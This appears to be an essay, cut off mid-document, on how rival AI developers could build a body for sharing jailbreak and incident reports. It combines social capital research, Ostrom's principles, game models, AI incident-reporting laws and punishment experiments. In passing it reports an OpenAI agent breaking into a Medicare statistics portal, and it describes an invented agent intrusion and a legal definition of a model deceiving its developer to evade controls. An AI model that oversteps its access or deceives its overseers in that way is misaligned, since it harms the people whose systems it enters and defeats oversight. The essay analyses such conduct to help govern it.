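- Information channels are relationships through which people learn things cheaply. People often maintain these relationships for some other reason, as when a scientist hears about new research by chatting with colleagues.
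- Norms, backed by praise and disapproval, can lead people to act in the group's interest instead of their own.

Norms tend to arise where one person's conduct affects others, but Coleman thought effective norms also depend on closure, meaning that the people affected know one another. Suppose A treats both B and C badly. If B and C have never met, each has to confront A alone, and neither learns that the other has the same complaint. If they know each other, they can confront A together, or C can support B for speaking out. A also gets a reputation, which can't form unless the people it deals with talk to each other.

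Coleman's own evidence comes from American high schools. Between their second and final years, 14.4% of students dropped out of public schools, 11.9% out of non-Catholic private schools and only 3.4% out of Catholic schools. Adjusting for the students' backgrounds barely changed these gaps. He argued that parents at a religious school belong to the same community, so they know each other and can watch over each other's children. Moving house breaks such ties, and with other factors held constant, the dropout rate rose from 11.8% for students who had never changed schools because of a move to 23.1% for those who had done so twice. But Coleman had no direct measure of whether the parents knew each other, and families that choose Catholic schools may differ in ways he didn't record. The results give modest support to the idea that closure helps parents, but they don't show whether it restrains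 competing companies.

The political scientist Robert Putnam used "social capital" to mean social networks and "the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that arise from them", as quoted in *Social capital*, an introduction on the education site infed. On this view, people who meet regularly come to expect each other to return favours and keep their word. It is hard to tell how much of this trust comes from meeting, because trusting people may also be more likely to join groups. Similarly, if members of a voluntary safety body share information well, they may have joined because they were already willing to share.

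Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, explained why continuing relations discourage misconduct in business. A firm deciding whether to trust another would rather rely on their past dealings than on general reputation, because information from those dealings is easy to get, detailed and known to be accurate. The other firm also has a financial reason to behave well, since it wants more business. Over time, people who do business together often develop a personal relationship, which leads them to expect honesty from each other.

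Granovetter compares a crowd in a burning theatre with a family in a burning house. The strangers may stampede because none of them can count on the rest to walk out calmly. The family members don't trample each other, because each trusts the others. However, in a single round of the reporting game, trusting a rival gives a company no reason to report. Family members also care whether the others survive. For the comparison to work, safety engineers would have to care about what happens to a rival's users, or their companies would have to expect to deal with each other many more times.

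### How a norm could form among six developers

Suppose six developers set up a body with no duty to warn and no penalties, only a meeting of safety engineers every two weeks. Company A's engineers find a fairly harmless jailbreak, which makes a model insult its users, and tell the others, since they risk little by doing so. An engineer at Company B tries the same wording, finds that it works on B's model too, and fixes the flaw that afternoon. A month later, B's testers find a jailbreak that makes a model give real help with writing malicious software. They feel they owe A a favour, so they call A the same day and then tell the rest.

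After half a year, the engineers know a good deal about one another. A and B send warnings quickly and include the exact wording. C's warnings were too vague for anyone to reproduce the flaw until an engineer at A explained what was missing. F has received eleven warnings and sent none. Engineers from B and C mention this to each other, and at the next meeting one of them asks F's engineer about it. If she has no good answer, the others may start calling F last or leaving out details that F would need. By this point the engineers have an unwritten norm, and she can tell her managers that F is losing information because it sends no warnings.

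This depends on closure, meaning that the members are all in direct contact with one another. Six companies form 15 pairs, and if engineers in every pair talk directly, somebody will soon notice that F never warns anyone. If each company instead sends its warnings only to the body's staff, who forward them without names, no member can tell who has been silent. Anonymity might make a nervous company more willing to share, but it would also stop members from thanking or criticising each other.

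The members also need a way to tell whether F is hiding flaws or has found none. They can test its public model, and if a wording that worked last week now fails, F has probably fixed the flaw. Employees who change companies also take knowledge with them. Granovetter observes that people in the United States change employers often enough that staff at other firms know many of them. Regular contact may therefore raise q, the chance of discovery in the reporting game, and members that value the relationship may also have a higher δ. But contact does much less to reveal a dangerous ability in a model that nobody outside the company has used.

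Knowing each other personally can also help members tell a mistake from a deliberate breach. If F fails to warn the others about a serious flaw, an engineer who has worked with F's team for a year can call and ask what happened. She may judge better than a committee of lawyers whether the answer is honest, which makes the members less likely to stop cooperating over a misunderstanding.

An obvious weakness is that F's managers could let their engineers share small flaws while hiding the one that threatens a launch. Granovetter concedes that trust creates such opportunities. The more people trust an embezzler, for example, the more he can steal. Granovetter thinks such cases are rare, but a safety body exists largely to deal with rare cases. AI developers also have less to lose than Coleman's diamond merchants. If the others exclude F, it loses their warnings but keeps its customers and most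 of its staff. Granovetter notes that even among the diamond merchants, insiders committed several well-publicised thefts.

### Businesses that ignore their contracts

Many businesses rely on such relationships even when they have signed a contract. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and many made machinery. He found that they often planned their dealings incompletely and seldom used the law to settle disputes. When a large packaging manufacturer checked its orders from sample days in four years, it found that each year it had failed to agree on terms or form a contract in roughly 60% to 75% of cases. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancellations expected to be able to cancel an order by paying the seller's main expenses, although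 the law also entitled the seller to lost profit. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had ever taken part in negotiations over a contract dispute with lawyers on both sides, and none had been through a trial.

Macaulay argued that businesses had other ways to make each other perform. They wanted repeat orders and worried about gossip in the trade. Salesmen and purchasing agents had sometimes dealt with each other for 25 years. A salesman facing an angry customer would put pressure on his own factory, much as F's engineer might put pressure on her managers. One purchasing agent said that you don't "read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. In a passage that Granovetter quotes, Macaulay adds that some businessmen disliked detailed contracts because the other side would then do only what the contract required.

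The businesses in Macaulay's study had advantages over AI developers. Buyers could usually test what they had bought, so both sides could tell whether the seller had kept its promise. A failed delivery was rarely a disaster, because a buyer could order from two suppliers. If an AI developer withholds a warning about a flaw, nobody may notice until someone exploits it, which could be catastrophic. Buyers and sellers also need each other, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

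Macaulay also found that companies wrote careful contracts for large or unusual deals. More than 100 lawyers worked on a 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. An American rubber company's contract to give technical assistance to a Japanese firm had 88 provisions. Sharing the details of a model's weaknesses seems closer to the rubber company's deal than to a routine order for packaging.

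Macaulay called his findings tentative and warned of possible sampling bias. Matthew Braham later criticised him for lacking a proper sample and statistics. In a reply quoted in *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay said Braham had misunderstood his argument and that many other researchers had found something similar in very different places.

### Risks that a contract cannot foresee

Contracts also have gaps because the people who write them can't foresee everything. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose work Granovetter discusses, argued that long, complicated business relationships run into events too unpredictable for an initial contract to cover. He didn't think a general promise to behave responsibly would fill these gaps, because nobody can enforce it and some people make it dishonestly.

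AI developers have more reason than most companies to expect such gaps. In a post accompanying Askell and colleagues' paper, OpenAI suggested that conventional regulation might work less well for AI because the technology develops quickly and developers know much more about it than regulators do. Developers who write their own rules know the technology better than regulators, but they can't foresee next year's models either.

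Suppose members have promised to report any jailbreak of a member's model within three days. One member then discovers that two companies' well-guarded models can get around their safeguards when a user makes them work together. A lawyer might argue that this isn't a jailbreak of either model. Engineers who are used to telling each other about anything they would want to hear about themselves would probably report it anyway. A written duty to report any "serious flaw" would cover the case, but members would still need a shared understanding of what counts as serious, which they may gain more easily from handling real cases than from longer definitions.

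Williamson's solution was to bring such dealings inside a single firm, where managers can settle disputes by giving orders. Rival developers can't do that and remain rivals. Granovetter replied that relationships between separate firms often work well enough. In the building trade, general contractors tend to keep the same subcontractors for years. A study of house-building in Massachusetts found that contractors very rarely employed more than two or three subcontractors in any one trade, although many others were available. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because a general contractor supervises the work on site and can see whether a subcontractor has done it.

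### Trust between strangers in an emergency

Norms take time to develop, and a serious incident could happen before the engineers know each other well. Temporary teams sometimes have to cooperate without any shared history. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) calls the trust that makes this possible "swift trust". Members have to decide quickly whether to rely on each other, using whatever information they have. According to the Wikipedia article *Swift trust theory*, the team assumes trust at the start, then checks and adjusts it as the work goes on.

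Engineers who have never met might have to work together on a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. One understands the filters that should have blocked it, and another can read the records of the accounts that used it. They can start work at once if each starts by assuming the others are honest and competent, and they can become more careful if someone's records turn out to be incomplete. This partly answers the worry that companies without agreed duties would spend an emergency negotiating.

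But people need some basis for trusting strangers. Kroeger, in *Little time but lots of trust*, identified seven possible bases in earlier research and tested their importance in a survey of 172 project managers. Some concern the composition of the team, which the organisers of a safety body can plan. For example, they could choose engineers for an emergency team in advance and tell every member who was chosen.

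Members of a project team also usually want the same result, whereas engineers responding to an AI incident work for rival companies. An engineer's lawyers may forbid her to give her counterparts the account records, even if she trusts them. Swift trust could help the engineers work together once they have permission, but someone at each company needs the authority to give it.

### Statements from the industry

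The Frontier Model Forum thinks information sharing depends on trust because each company both contributes and benefits. This resembles Coleman's account of obligations, in which a person who does a favour must believe the recipient will return it. The Forum also thinks companies can respond to an incident better if they already have relationships with the outsiders whose help they may need.

However, the Forum wants companies to get the structure of a sharing scheme right at the start, "before trust has eroded or participation has declined". In its view, some rules protect trust, such as its members' written limits on using shared information, while others weaken it, such as a duty to report every shared finding.

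In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called accidents with new technology unavoidable and said that "we should have a great culture of transparent reporting about them", as quoted by CNA. He thought that learning from accidents quickly might help the industry avoid catastrophic ones. A culture of reporting sounds much like an emergent norm, but in the quoted remarks Altman didn't explain how it would develop, who should receive the reports or what should happen to a company that didn't report. OpenAI was also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body at the time, so his remark is not an argument against written rules.

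### Who would build the relationships

Coleman himself gave a reason to doubt that enough trust would develop unaided. People who build social capital usually get only a small part of the benefit. In some schools, he wrote, a few mothers maintain most of the contacts among parents. If one of them takes a full-time job, that may be the right decision for her family, but the other parents also lose something, and she has little reason to consider their loss. People therefore create most social capital as a by-product of other activities, and create less than would be best for the group.

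AI developers could have the same problem. Suppose a regular meeting of safety engineers would be worth 2 to each of six companies and would cost 6 to run. The total benefit would be 12, but no company would run the meeting alone, because it would pay 6 for a benefit of 2. If all six split the cost, each pays 1 and gains a net 1. But each would gain more by free riding, or attending without paying, so they may need to agree on fees before they can develop informal norms. Individual engineers have a similar problem. An employer may not reward an engineer for getting to know her counterparts at other companies, and when she changes careers, her former colleagues lose those contacts.

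To remedy this in the upbringing of children, Coleman suggested replacing some of the spontaneous organisation of families and communities with formal organisation. Supporters of binding duties could cite this, but a formal organisation need not impose penalties. It could pay staff to arrange meetings, joint exercises and temporary exchanges of engineers, building relationships that no company would build alone. Coleman also thought the problem was less severe for norms, because people usually establish them on purpose and get much of the benefit themselves. With only six large developers, each would get a fairly large share of that benefit.

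An organisation can also become useful for purposes its founders didn't have in mind. Coleman describes a social club of New York printers whose members later used it to find jobs. Similarly, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to coordinate through the existing Frontier Model Forum. A group of engineers who met to discuss jailbreaks might be able to help in an emergency nobody had planned for.

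### What close groups hide and whom they exclude

Close relationships can support bad norms as well as good ones. Coleman's example of social capital among firms is the exchange of information that lets an industry fix prices. Granovetter describes a large chemical plant whose head office sent people to count parts. The counts were supposed to be a surprise, but somebody usually warned the managers, who hid parts in basements, dirty pits and departments the counters had already visited. The managers cooperated better in hiding parts than they usually did in their official work.

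Members of a safety body could cooperate in the same way, warning each other about every jailbreak but expecting that nobody will tell a regulator or journalist how dangerous some were. An engineer who told the public would then face disapproval from the other members, even if her company had always warned its rivals promptly.

Close groups also tend to exclude outsiders, as the sociologist Alejandro Portes stressed in a 1998 review of research on social capital. CNA reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to how the companies decide who writes them and who can take part. Exclusion could also make AI less safe, since a developer outside the group might not hear about a jailbreak that every member had already fixed.

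The group could reduce both dangers by inviting independent researchers and government officials to its meetings, because members would find it harder to keep secrets from the public with outsiders present. But companies might then say less, especially if they thought an official could use their words against them. The group could also admit more developers, but this would reduce closure somewhat. Six members form 15 pairs, whereas twenty form 190, and few engineers could know their counterparts at 19 other companies well. A body of that size would probably have to have someone track which members had sent warnings, which would be a form of formal monitoring.

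## Designs that fix a few rules first and add the rest later

A safety body could also start with a few written rules and let its members add more as they learn what goes wrong. Procedural rules, such as a reporting deadline, are easiest to agree on before any member has something to hide, while technical standards are best left until members know more.

Penalties are hard to set either at the outset or later. A company will resist a fine once it expects to pay one, but at the outset nobody can say how large a fine must be to deter concealment, or how often it would punish honest mistakes.

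### Ostrom's design principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. She compared these communities with others that had failed, and found eight "design principles" behind the arrangements that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
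2. The rules on what people may take and what they must contribute suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and they are either users themselves or answerable to the users.
5. Sanctions are graduated, which means they start small and rise with repetition or gravity.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
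7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups organise within larger ones.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 allowed each villager to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who sent more, and he kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the limit.

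Ostrom thought small first penalties worked because most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do. An offender who gets a small fine learns that somebody is watching, and everyone else sees that they aren't fools for complying. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year might only make the offender resentful. She later tested part of this reasoning in laboratory experiments. A safety body could send a private reminder to a member whose warning about a jailbreak arrives two days late, and save its fines for members that hide a jailbreak.

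AI developers share some of the conditions in Ostrom's cases. They are few in number, they deal with each other repeatedly, and an accident at one could bring a public backlash against all of them. They also know more about their technology than an outside rule-maker would.

Other conditions don't hold for AI developers. Villagers who expected their children to use the same pasture valued the future highly, and none of them could hope to take over the whole mountain within a year. An AI developer may think that the next few releases will decide the race. Villagers could see each other's cows, but a developer can't see the flaws that a rival has found and kept quiet. The villagers also had generations to correct bad rules.

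The most important difference between villages and AI developers may be who suffers when a rule is broken. Overgrazing mainly hurt the villagers who made the rules, so a monitor answerable to them had reason to be strict. Much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on the public, so a monitor who answers only to the developers might be too lenient. Ostrom's work therefore supports particular features, such as small first penalties and rules that members can revise, better than it supports the hope that developers would build an adequate institution on their own.

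### A model of commitments that companies join freely

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model to ask whether it is better to punish all risky development or only teams that break a promise to be careful. In the model, two teams race to finish a technology, which takes W rounds at normal speed. Each round, a team either takes safety precautions at a cost c or skips them and moves s times as fast. The teams share a small market benefit b every round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which the teams split if they tie. A team that skips precautions has a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it gained.

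In the main calculations, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. The prize is so large that b and c hardly matter. If both teams are careful, each expects B/(2W) per round. If both skip precautions, they finish sooner, and each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W). Together they therefore do better by being careful if (1 − p)s < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/s, or about 33% when s = 1.5.

But a team that skips precautions against a careful rival takes the whole prize. If a team thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or not, being careful is the better choice only when 3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s), a threshold of about 78%. The table shows the result.

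| Chance of disaster | Better for the two teams together | What teams come to do without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Only the middle row needs intervention. A team in the model can punish a rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. If teams punish everyone who skips precautions, and punishing slows the rival a lot but the punisher only a little, they become careful even when the chance of disaster is below 33% and both teams would gain from moving faster. Someone who knew p could limit punishment to the middle row, but p is hard to estimate when a technology is new.

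Han and colleagues then let the teams agree before the race to take precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and only a team that accepted it can face punishment. There are five strategies:

- A punishing committer accepts the agreement, keeps it, and punishes a partner that breaks it. If the other team refuses to commit, it skips precautions too.
- A non-punishing committer behaves in the same way but leaves punishment to others.
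- A cheat accepts the agreement and skips precautions anyway.
- An open risk-taker refuses the agreement and skips precautions.
- An independent careful team refuses the agreement but takes precautions anyway.

The model has 100 teams, which tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. When the chance of disaster is low, open risk-takers come to dominate because nobody is allowed to punish them. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, committers who punish dominate, and independent careful teams take over as the risk rises further. The teams therefore mostly do what is best for the group, without anyone having to know the chance of disaster.

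This works in the middle range because refusing to commit brings no advantage. When a team that openly takes risks meets one that commits to safety and punishes others, the committed team skips precautions too, so the risk-taker can't exploit its care. The arrangement resembles a contract that takes effect only once named rivals have signed. The outcome is similar if an outside institution does the punishing. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. The result therefore supports voluntary commitments with effective penalties, but gives little support for relying on promises alone.

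The model also depends on assumptions that favour the commitments. Every breach is discovered, so q in the reporting game is effectively 1, and teams never leave an agreement halfway through a race. The race is short and has only two teams, each with a fixed strategy, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more teams. They also assume that precautions always take time and money.

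A more serious problem is that a disaster in the model harms only the team that causes it, so skipping precautions can count as the better choice even at a 30% chance of disaster. Suppose a disaster also does the public harm worth ten times the prize. With s = 1.5, skipping precautions is then better overall only if 1.5(1 − 11p) > 1, which requires the chance of disaster, p, to be below about 3%. For the worst AI risks, over-regulation is therefore a much smaller worry than in the original model, and a company's freedom to refuse the agreement is more dangerous. One answer is to leave most commitments voluntary but have the law set a minimum for everyone.

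### Learning what to put in a contract

Companies that sign an agreement may learn from experience what it should contain. In *Learning to Contract* (2004), Kyle Mayer and Nicholas Argyres studied 11 contracts that a personal computer maker and one of its suppliers signed between 1989 and 1997. The terms changed considerably, and changes in what the companies had at stake could not fully explain why. Mayer and Argyres concluded that the companies had largely been learning how to work together, including how to write contracts with each other. The companies learned gradually, often from problems that had already come up.

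Experience can improve written terms rather than make them unnecessary. The two companies used what they learned to write better contracts, and the members of a safety body could do the same. If one company's warnings are too vague for anyone to reproduce the flaw, members could add a rule requiring each warning to include the jailbreak's exact wording. They might not have thought of this rule when they founded the body, or might have spent weeks arguing over details that turned out not to matter.

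However, the study covers only one business relationship, and two companies can change a contract much more easily than six can. Mistakes also did fairly little harm, since a clause missing from a computer maker's contract may lead to a late delivery or a dispute over who pays. A safety body that learns only from its own failures might not discover a missing rule until somebody is badly hurt. It could reduce this risk by rehearsing invented incidents and studying near misses.

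### The pyramid of penalties

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to decide how hard to punish. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases end, the regulator persuades a company to put things right. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then criminal penalties. The last two steps are suspending the company's licence and revoking it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

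Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies have mixed motives. Many want to obey the law, and a regulator that begins with punishment may turn them into opponents. Others obey only if disobeying would leave them worse off. A regulator usually can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with, but it can find out by starting gently and watching the response. Persuasion also works better if the company knows the regulator can punish it severely.

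A joint safety body could easily provide the lower levels of such a pyramid. Its staff could telephone a member about a late report, then write to its chief executive, and then tell the other members. The top would be harder to provide, because a private body can usually do no more than expel a member. An expelled developer would keep its customers and stop receiving warnings that might make its models safer. Only a public authority could keep the developer's models off the market or impose a fine that it can't escape by leaving the body.

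### What public law can supply

Some governments already have part of such a layer in place. The table compares three laws with Australia's plan of November 2026. The duties shown for the European Union's AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

| Law or plan | Date of effect | Deadline for incident reports | Outside checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
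| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developers must publish how they use outside evaluators, but need not hire any | $1 million per violation |
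| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Australia's plan | No date yet; bill due in 2027 | "Rapidly", with no period set | Developers must allow independent evaluation | "Significant", with no amount set |

European law fixes a few rules first and adds the rest later. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines. A company that follows the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do. Because the deadlines are in the code, officials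 can revise them without amending the Act.

In the reporting game, a fine of $500 million was needed to deter a developer with a one-in-four chance of being caught. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be higher, at $600 million, but California's maximum for one violation is far too small to matter by itself. The game is only an illustration, but it suggests that the American laws will have to work mainly through publicity and companies' wish to obey the law.

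Australia's plan followed a delay in reporting a breach. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics, and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said it learned of the incident only in August, Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* reports.

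A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward to August but probably not to June, because such deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident. They can even give a company a reason not to look very hard for incidents. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep and check records of what agents do.

The Australian plan would require developers to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The government has not yet defined "frontier AI company" or "reportable incident". It has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of misaligned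 behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

Information Age reports that the review also suggested considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. If Australia adopted these, its regulator would have penalties near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Developers may not object to the lower levels. According to Okaz, OpenAI and Anthropic said at parliamentary hearings in October that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them.

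Public reporting could still discourage companies from speaking openly, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use information volunteered by a company when taking enforcement action against it. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar. A company's lawyers may let its engineers describe a near miss in useful detail only if the protections are broad enough.

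These laws also leave a joint body plenty to do. Under California's law, a "critical safety incident" involves either certain kinds of serious actual harm or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A jailbreak that testers find before anyone misuses it would not normally qualify. The reports also go to public authorities, and the deadlines in the table do not require developers to warn their rivals. The law could therefore deal with serious harm while a joint body handles near misses and warnings between companies. A member that left the body would still have to obey the law.

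### An invented body with four rules

An invented example shows how the private part might work. Six developers, A to F, set up an incident-response body and sign four rules:

1. A member must report an incident within three days of confirming it. Incidents include any break-in by its agents, even during a test. The member keeps dated records, which the body may ask to see after a complaint.
2. Reports go to a neutral recipient, who works for the body and for none of the members. She passes the technical details to everyone.
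3. No member may use a report commercially, for instance by telling customers about a rival's incident. This ban continues after a member leaves.
4. A member must give six months' notice before leaving, and has to follow all the rules during that time.

The body starts without fines, but its members also agree in writing to two triggers for stricter rules. The first takes effect once the recipient finds that any member has concealed an incident. She names that member to the others and gains the right to inspect every member's records without waiting for a complaint. From then on, concealment also carries a fine. Members have 60 days to agree on the amount, and if they fail, it is $100 million. If a member conceals an incident after that, the second trigger doubles its fine and requires the recipient to inform a public regulator.

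On 1 March, D's engineers confirm that one of its agents broke into a software supplier's network during a test. D plans to launch a new model on 20 March. Its managers think there is a one-in-four chance that anyone will find out, and there is no fine yet. With the payoffs in the reporting game and a discount factor of 0.6, D does better by saying nothing, and the 4 March deadline passes without a report.

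On 10 April, E reports a similar break-in on time. It is less nervous about reporting because rule 3 stops D from mentioning the break-in to E's customers. The recipient circulates the details, and B finds and repairs the same weakness in its own agents. D stays silent. On 20 May, the supplier traces the earlier intrusion to D and complains to the recipient, who asks for D's records and finds that its report is 77 days late.

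D can't claim it was going to report "promptly", because the rule sets a deadline in days. The recipient names D to the other members and starts inspecting everyone's records. If this raises the chance of discovery to one in two, the default fine of $100 million would be just enough to deter a company like D, though not if a decisive launch were at stake.

If D gives notice on 1 June, it must stay and submit to inspections until 1 December, so it can't avoid questions by resigning. But the first break-in came to light through the supplier rather than through the rules, and D's only punishment was embarrassment. To learn from experience, the members had to go through one concealment that they had no means of deterring. This may be a good approach if small failures usually come before disastrous ones, and a terrible one if the first concealed incident is a catastrophe. Members could reduce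 the danger by setting fines from the first day for a short list of the gravest incidents, such as the loss of a model that can help make biological weapons.

### Whether members would block the penalties

Critics of such designs can argue that members will never adopt penalties that are left until later. Suppose that before any incident, each of the six members thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine of 5, an expected cost of 0.5, and that the fine would bring it better warnings worth 1. All six would gain by adopting the fine. But a member that is already hiding an incident and expects discovery would pay 5 for the same benefit, so it would vote against the fine. If the body requires unanimity, that member can block the fine while claiming to have doubts about the wording.

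Majority voting would help, but several members might be hiding something at once, so the default amount is a better protection. Because the fine takes effect whether or not the members agree, a member that wants to avoid it gains nothing by stalling and has to persuade the others to choose a lower figure. Members could also pay a deposit when they join, so the body doesn't have to collect money from a company that refuses to pay. The recipient, not the members, should decide whether somebody has concealed an incident, because members could protect a colleague by finding that the trigger had not been met.

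None of this would stop the members from agreeing to abolish the triggers. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about a similar problem, in which regulators and companies become too close, and suggested giving public interest groups a full part in the process. A safety body could give independent members a vote on any change to its penalties. A law could also require public notice before such a change.

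The signatories of the White House Accord added deadlines about two months after signing, so companies sometimes accept more demanding terms later. But missing a deadline carries no known penalty, which makes the deadlines weak evidence that the same companies would accept fines.

Adopting the four-rule body largely means accepting the argument for binding duties, since its triggers and default fine are obligations agreed in advance. The design only postpones using the fine and choosing its size until members have seen at least one real case. That delay may still make a body easier to found, because a company can sign without expecting to pay anything soon. If a company refuses to agree even to a postponed fine, the others have some reason to doubt that it would accept one after an incident.

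## Whether monitoring and sanctions build trust or weaken it

A fine may change how willingly members cooperate, even if they all accept it. Supporters of binding duties think developers will trust each other more if they know that a rival would be penalized for hiding a flaw. Advocates of norms fear crowding out, in which formal rules or payments weaken people's willingness to cooperate. For example, an engineer who used to warn her counterparts because she thought it was right may start asking whether the contract requires it.

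Cooperation can also increase without any increase in trust. A large enough fine could make all six developers report their flaws without any of them learning whether the others would report voluntarily. A safety body needs the reports more than it needs trust, but it relies on trust for everything its rules don't cover.

### Penalties among students

After studying village commons, Elinor Ostrom tested penalties in the laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner put students in groups of eight that shared a resource. Each student earned more by using it heavily, but heavy use by everyone destroyed most of its value. Some groups could discuss what to do, some let students pay a fee to fine one another, and some could talk and then decide whether to have fines. The table shows how much of the largest possible gain the groups achieved when they had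 enough money to overuse the resource badly.

| What the group had | Share of possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion and imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion and fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone helped a great deal, which supports the advocates of norms. Without talk, students were worse off with fines than without them, because they spent more on punishing each other than they gained. The groups that chose to have fines did best and broke their agreements 4% of the time. Groups that declined fines broke their agreements 42% of the time and achieved 56% of the possible gain. However, only a few groups made this choice, and those that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

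The students in these groups also had financial reasons to cooperate, because they met repeatedly, could build reputations and didn't know when the game would end. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, removed those reasons. They had 112 students at the University of Zurich play anonymously in groups of four. In each round a student received 20 tokens and could contribute any number to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group received 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one student contributed everything and the others nothing, she ended with 8 and they had 28 each.

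The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could punish each other after seeing what each member had given. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Many students paid to punish others, which a purely selfish student would never do, and contributions rose sharply.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
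|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, punished students gave more in the next round in 89% of cases. But these groups earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds. They began to gain in the fourth, and by the last round they were earning about 20% more.

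The fall in contributions without punishment is also a warning for bodies that rely on goodwill. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes such falls to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give slightly less than them. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall below 4 after nine more rounds. If safety engineers each send slightly fewer warnings than they receive, warnings could dwindle in the same way without anyone deciding to stop cooperating.

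Fehr and Gächter's results also allow a rough test of crowding out, because some groups had punishment first and others had it second. Contributions fell immediately when punishment ended. But over the next ten rounds, the fixed groups that had just lost it contributed an average of 7.4 tokens, compared with 7.6 in groups that had not yet had it. The difference was larger among students who changed groups each round, at about 3.4 against 4.5, but that comparison is based on only three sessions. Punishment therefore did little or no lasting damage to cooperation in this experiment, but the students didn't learn to cooperate without it either.

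Seeing what others did had little effect without a way to punish them. In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention two extra sessions in which students saw every member's contribution but could not punish anyone. These students gave no more than those who saw only the total. However, they were anonymous, so they had no reputations to lose. A developer that never sends a warning could become known for it.

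Punishment has worked much less well in some other places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In several of the less cooperative cities, many participants punished people who had contributed more than they did, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (2013), by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, combined 83 studies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies where people generally trust each other. Societies differ in many ways besides trust, but this finding is evidence against treating trust and penalties simply as alternatives.

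### A fine that increased lateness

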